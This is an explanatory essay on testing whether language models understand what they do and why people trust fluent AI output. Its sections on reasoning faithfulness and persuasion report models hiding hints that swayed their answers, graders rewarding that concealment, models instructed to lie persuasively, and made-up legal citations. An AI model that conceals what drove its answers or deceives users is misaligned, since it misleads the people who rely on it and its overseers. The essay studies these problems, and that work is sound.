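These rates are hard to interpret because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. Writing a Shakespearean sonnet is much harder than defining one, and plenty of people who can define an equilibrium in game theory would struggle to construct a game that has one at specified odds. The researchers argue from selected examples that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make such mistakes, which is convincing for the rhyme but less so for the games. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, but each had at most nine.

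A second test checks whether models agree with themselves, so it needs no human comparison. The models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether each one fitted. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. Two models trained to write out their reasoning did far better, with o3-mini scoring 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.04. But when models made up questions, answered them and graded their own answers under strict instructions, the same two scored 0.66 and 0.50, so reasoning didn't remove every inconsistency.

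All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have published a replication on current ones. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Whatever the current rates are, anyone who uses a human exam to show that a model understands something still needs a reason to think that the model's mistakes resemble people's.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) compared the mistakes of recent models with those of people. They wrote 544 questions that should be easy for anyone, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the wording or the picture but need the same skill.

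Eighteen models tried each question six times. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

The score for a family is very sensitive to single errors. If a model gets *c* of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all right is

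C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *c*. For *c* = 5 this is 5/15, or one third. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right therefore scores 33% for that family.

If every answer had the same independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of 16 in a row would be *p*^16. This table compares that figure with the actual results for some of the models:

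| Model | Right on one try | *p*^16 | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

(Refusals count as errors, which costs Claude Opus 5.5 about four points in the last column.)

All the models scored higher than they would have if their errors were independent, because they tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. The top five averaged 96.9% on one try. Independent errors would lower that to 60% over 16 tries. If the models always failed certain questions and never failed others, and the failed questions were scattered at random among the families, they would score 0.969^4, or 88%. If they lacked whole skills, so that the failed questions filled entire families, they would still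 score 97%. Their actual score of 85.8% is closest to the 88% expected from scattered failures.

A typical leading model, then, can count the objects in three pictures correctly every time and get the fourth wrong nearly every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail for lack of ability, because the top models solved every family at least once in 16 tries. That test is easy to pass, since one right answer to any of a family's four questions is enough. Trying again hardly helped GPT-6.2 Astra on the questions it failed. Its chance of getting a question right at least once was 97.8% with one try and 97.9% with four.

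About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason less, its score for 16 correct answers in a row fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors by cause, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

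Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a group of earlier models had failed it. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and these percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates for everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, which makes the comparison among them fairer, but the questions are still not typical.

People also make mistakes on the exam. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. Individual answers to the remaining questions were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on one try. Nobody tested people on the variants or measured how they would do on 16 answers in a row. A picture that 15 of the 18 models failed may be harder for people too, although reviewers had checked that its answer was clear.

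The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Kelly and colleagues don't use the term "keystone", but this is what we would expect to see if *F*_l ≠ *F*_h. A model that does well on logical deduction still has to be tested on counting, even though an examiner wouldn't bother to check this for a person who is good at logic.

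### Altered sums and towers of discs

Tests that alter familiar questions have been central to a longer dispute about whether language models reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a popular set of school arithmetic questions into templates whose names and numbers could change. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. Most models did better on the original questions than on the typical altered set, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

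Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. An invented example is "A shop sold 12 red pens and 8 blue ones, 3 of which were slightly scratched. How many pens did it sell?" A model that subtracts the 3 has probably learned that every number in a school problem gets used. Showing the models worked examples with similar distractions didn't fix this weakness.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models couldn't reason logically and were copying steps from their training data, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They highlighted that one model's best and worst scores on the 50 altered sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and another's by about 15. But if a model gets 80% of questions right and its errors are independent, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points. Its best and worst scores out of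 50 would typically differ by about 18 points by chance alone. Changing the names and numbers also made a negligible difference to GPT-4o, then one of the best models. The effect of adding irrelevant remarks is better evidence that models used a shortcut, though the models tested are now two years old.

Several of the same researchers at Apple then tested models that write out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles whose difficulty could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

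On easy versions of the puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than similar models without written reasoning. On harder versions they did better, but beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the experiment had failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". The models had to list every move within about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 discs need about 82,000, so no model could have finished, however well it reasoned. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible. Actors and their agents had to cross a river, and no actor could be with someone else's agent unless their own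 was there. The experiment used a boat that held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs.

Ordinary slips might explain the failures that the length limit can't, on towers whose solutions fit within it. A solver that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would produce a perfect list for ten discs in 0.999^1,023, or 36%, of attempts. For 12 discs the figure is under 2%, so the solver would often score zero in the 25 attempts each model had. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models did no better when given an explicit algorithm, which also suggests that they failed in carrying out the steps. People who know the method would also make mistakes in a list of 4,095 moves, and could write a program instead. The reply recommends accepting other forms of solution for this reason.

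The result still has some value, because a system that can't follow a procedure for long is unreliable at long tasks, whether or not it understands them. But the experiment didn't establish a general limit on reasoning, and later developments soon undercut the stronger conclusions that people drew from it.

### What the Riemann hypothesis changes

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how disorienting it was to see a credible critique of AI reasoning followed by gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. It also reports that on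 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude.

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers checked within a day that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the code doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove.

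Claude can't have memorised the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because no finished proof existed. Persuasive writing can't explain the result either, because Lean rejects an invalid step however well it reads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, answers the possible objection that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He says the Riemann Hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

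Blind trial and error is not a plausible explanation either. If a proof had 1,000 steps with ten options at each, there would be 10^1,000 possible proofs to try. A checker that approved only the right option at each step would cut this to 10,000 tries at most. But Lean reports only whether a step is valid, and countless valid steps do not help complete the proof. Alpöge and Claude between them had to judge which valid steps were worth pursuing.

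Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. Every step of this proof is logical and its goal was novel, so by that definition, whatever produced the proof was reasoning. This result doesn't fit the claim that language models can only replay steps from their training data, unless "replay" includes combining old steps into new mathematics, which is most of what human mathematicians do.

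Claude was part of a system that included a mathematician and a proof checker, so it did not do all the reasoning alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where two ideas looked likely to combine. Claude contributed an essential idea near the end of the proof.

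A checker also makes consistency matter much less. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 16 unchecked answers in a row right only 19% of the time. If a checker catches each wrong answer and allows up to three more independent attempts at it, that rises to 99.8%. This helps explain how Anthropic's technology could contribute to such a proof while Claude Fable 5.2, its best model on Kelly's exam, missed about one easy question in 15. (Alpöge may have used a different model.) No checker catches a model's miscount of the mugs, and the same model will often miscount them on another attempt.

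Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for this proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If so, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The proof can't settle this, because there is no comparable way to check a wedding plan.

It is also unclear whether anyone yet understands *why* the hypothesis is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". On an ability-based account, producing the proof is strong evidence of understanding. Woodward's test also requires knowing things like which assumptions the argument could do without and where it would fail if the function were different. Alpöge's code also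 proves a more general version for a family of related functions, so the method isn't confined to one case. But someone would have to ask Claude about further changes to find out how much it can explain.

### Building a better test

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt the ones psychologists use with babies and animals. Ordinary exams can be so short because examiners assume that test-takers make mistakes the way adults do. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't assume this.

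A good test needs questions that the model can't have seen. Shojaee and colleagues point out that people did better on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse. A likely reason is that the older questions were in the training data. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to avoid this. New questions are not enough, though, because they can follow patterns the model has already seen.

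The tester therefore also has to alter the pattern. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes how Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles. Told that "abcd" becomes "abce" and asked what "ijkl" becomes, people and models both answer "ijkm". The researchers then supplied a rearranged alphabet, for example with "b" and "u" swapped. People still did well, but all the GPT models tested did worse. Those were early models, so the experiment provides little evidence about current ones, but the design is still good, partly because people took the same altered test.

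An altered question is most useful when a shortcut predicts a particular wrong answer. In the rearranged alphabet, "b" comes after "t", so "qrst" should become "qrsb". A model that relies on the familiar alphabet will answer "qrsu". If errors were random, each of the 25 wrong letters would account for about 4% of them, so a model that usually errs by answering "qrsu" is almost certainly using the old alphabet. The tester should also ask about "ijkl", where both alphabets give the same answer. If the model fails there too, it may have trouble with the long instructions. Pfungst used the same logic when he tested a horse on 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, since only a horse that was watching him would give that answer.

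Finally, the tester has to repeat the questions. A model that fails 17% of the time would still get 16 right answers in a row in about one of every 20 attempts. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 right answers in a row. The questions also need to vary, because a model that has no trouble with three pictures may fail on a fourth every time.

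## Why do people take fluent output for understanding?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease or a rash judges the reply much as they would judge a person's, without testing 300 variations of the question. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe this tendency to attribute human traits to technology as automatic and unconscious, and note that even technical experts have it.

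Judging people's understanding by their fluency works well. Suppose 80% of people who know contract law can give a clear, detailed answer to a question about it, and 5% of those who don't can bluff one. If a stranger is equally likely to know the subject or not, a clear, detailed answer should raise your estimate that they know it from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. Now suppose a language model writes such an answer 99% of the time, whether or not it has the facts. If it is equally likely to have them or not, the same calculation gives 0.99/(0.99 + 0.99), or 50%, so a clear answer is no evidence that the model has the facts.

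These numbers are invented, but models do write fluently about things they have failed to learn, because style is easier to learn than facts. People also take a relevant reply as a sign that someone has listened and has a reason for answering. In the 1960s, a much simpler program gave relevant replies without understanding what people said or having any reason to answer.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, describes a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. It searched each sentence for a keyword and then tried the templates that went with that keyword. For "It seems that you hate me", one template is

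(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. This splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule builds the reply:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third part, so ELIZA typed "What makes you think I hate you". The program had no information about hatred, and a made-up verb would have worked just as well. When it found no keyword, it made an empty remark or went back to something the user had said earlier.

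Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge and insight they attribute to the listener.

Richard Wallace, quoted by Seton Hill University, tells a well-known story in which Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of everyone's conversations with ELIZA. Weizenbaum was shocked that such a simple program could get people to reveal personal information. The story is weaker evidence that users thought ELIZA understood them than it may seem, since people also object when someone reads their diary, which they know can't understand them.

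### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence and its users' confidence in it. They had 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned, which participants couldn't see.

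On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, people's estimates favoured the right answer about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities favoured it 75% to 78% of the time.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference too small to mean much.

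When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging the model's accuracy. But their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one.

Explanations don't always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were about as confident in their decisions with either of two kinds of explanation as with none (5.70 to 5.78 on a seven-point scale). They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high. People rated their confidence in their own decisions, not in the model's accuracy, which may account for some of the difference.

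In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether 1,530 American adults would find a simulated chatbot more trustworthy if it called itself "I" rather than "the system". The wording had no consistent effect, but adding a voice to the text made the chatbot seem more human and its answers seem more accurate.

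Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that people who thought a model was intelligent were more likely to take its advice, but those who thought it was conscious were not. So reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings probably won't make them check its answers. A chatbot's manner can still matter, though. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with a warm chatbot more than with a neutral one when both were wrong.

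### Five conversations with a bad adviser

People might learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by having participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. (Some participants got a mixture.) In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had originally answered. The table shows how often it won the fifth argument:

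| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Model previously always right | Model previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four bad answers in a row did not reduce the model's influence. (The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.) With feedback, participants became more cautious, mostly because they lost trust in the bad adviser. Their trust in the good one was high from the start.

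Participants sometimes resisted false claims. When the model disagreed with them in the early conversations of the later experiment, those without feedback accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But without confirmation that they were right to resist, they trusted the model no less afterwards.

In a final experiment, people went along with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the advisers'. Of the people who talked to it, 94% realised it was an AI, so they weren't simply mistaking it for a person.

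All these figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. An ordinary assistant usually has no assigned answer to defend.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and others that gave people wrong answers from an AI. The share saying "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, though wrong advice made some fall inevitable. Paying people for right answers barely helped.

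### Reasons that leave something out

Asking the model how it got its answer is an unreliable safeguard, because a model can give a convincing account of a method it didn't use, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. Researchers test such accounts by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an added line such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When a model switched to D, a second model judged whether its written reasoning identified the professor's opinion as the cause of the switch, rather than merely repeating the line.

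DeepSeek-R1, which training had taught to reason at length, admitted the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without that training. The rate depended heavily on the hint. When the hint was a black square beside one option, DeepSeek-R1 admitted following it 25% of the time. When a user simply replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models that changed their answers almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason. (Models sometimes switch answers by chance, so even a perfectly candid one would score a little below 100%.)

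Training on ratings may make this worse. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and it gave higher scores to those that hid the hint's influence. A rater may mark down "the professor chose B, so I will too" but see an invented argument for B as good work.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually miss them. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

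Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. They took responses that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written steps had contributed to the result even though they were incomplete.

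The models also answered each question repeatedly. One small model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time. However, a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would do as well, since 1 − 0.87^16 is 0.89, and a user normally sees only one attempt. Extra attempts hardly helped with the black squares.

Written reasoning therefore helps readers find mistakes, because they can check each step, but it is much less useful for ruling out influences that don't appear in it.

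### Invented cases in court

There is a long public record of lawyers relying on AI output without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, a lawyer cited case law that ChatGPT had made up. A federal court in New York ruled on this in June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, lists ten fabrications in the case.

Invented citations can be very detailed. Cronkite News (2025) describes an Arizona brief in which three non-existent cases had case numbers and the initials of real federal judges. The judge in the case found that 12 of the brief's 19 citations were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. A case number in a document written by a person is good evidence that somebody looked the case up, but a language model can produce one just by predicting text.

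*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the database contained about 712 decisions from around the world at the end of 2025. By 10 October 2026, the total had tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that tracks them. The count includes some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. It also depends on how many people use AI and how carefully courts check, so the increase doesn't show that models have become less reliable.

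UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved documents before answering.

### Dismissing what works

Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would make it seem less intelligent. Once people see how a program works, he wrote, they think they could have written it themselves and move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. That reaction is reasonable for ELIZA, because its rules account for every reply. Saying that language models only predict the next word doesn't explain them as fully, because nobody could use that description to work out how to write a program that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis.

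In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without a good reason. One form is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. For example, a model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" but do badly when asked which sentence is better, because it has difficulty answering questions about grammar.

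Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Critics of the puzzles with a rearranged alphabet argue that these puzzles test analogy and also counting, which models do poorly without tools.

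This defence could excuse any failure. It is convincing for the nested sentences because the models succeeded once the obstacle was gone. Without such a test, a hidden ability is only a possibility. The distinction also matters less to users, who get a wrong answer whether the model lacks the ability or fails to use it.

The other form of the bias is to discount a model's success because its method differs from ours. Claude doesn't add numbers the way people learn to in school, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method should be judged by whether it works generally, including on new cases.

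Too much suspicion also causes practical problems. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the rejected answers were right 39% of the time. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* fact-checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

### What a user can check

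The most useful habit is to get feedback on a model's answers before relying on them. If you want to use a model for tax questions, for example, you can first test it on several whose answers you already know or can look up, including a few unusual ones. Jones's participants learned whom to trust when they saw the right answers. A good record in one subject may not carry over to another.

A source that a model cites is worth opening to check that it supports the claim. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support, so a link alone shouldn't count for much.

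It helps to leave your own guess out of the question, since a model may follow it without saying so. If you have already given it, you can start a new conversation and suggest the opposite. An answer that changes with your suggestion is not independent evidence. Asking the same question several times can expose an unstable answer, but agreement proves less than it seems. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can confidently repeat the same error across attempts. The paper recommends using a model's stated confidence to decide what to check, not as a guarantee.

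How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A lawyer can look up 19 citations in an afternoon, and a programmer can run the code. Advice about whether to change careers is harder to check, because the result may take years to appear and will depend on many other things. The user can still ask which facts the advice depends on, such as salaries or entry requirements, and look those up.
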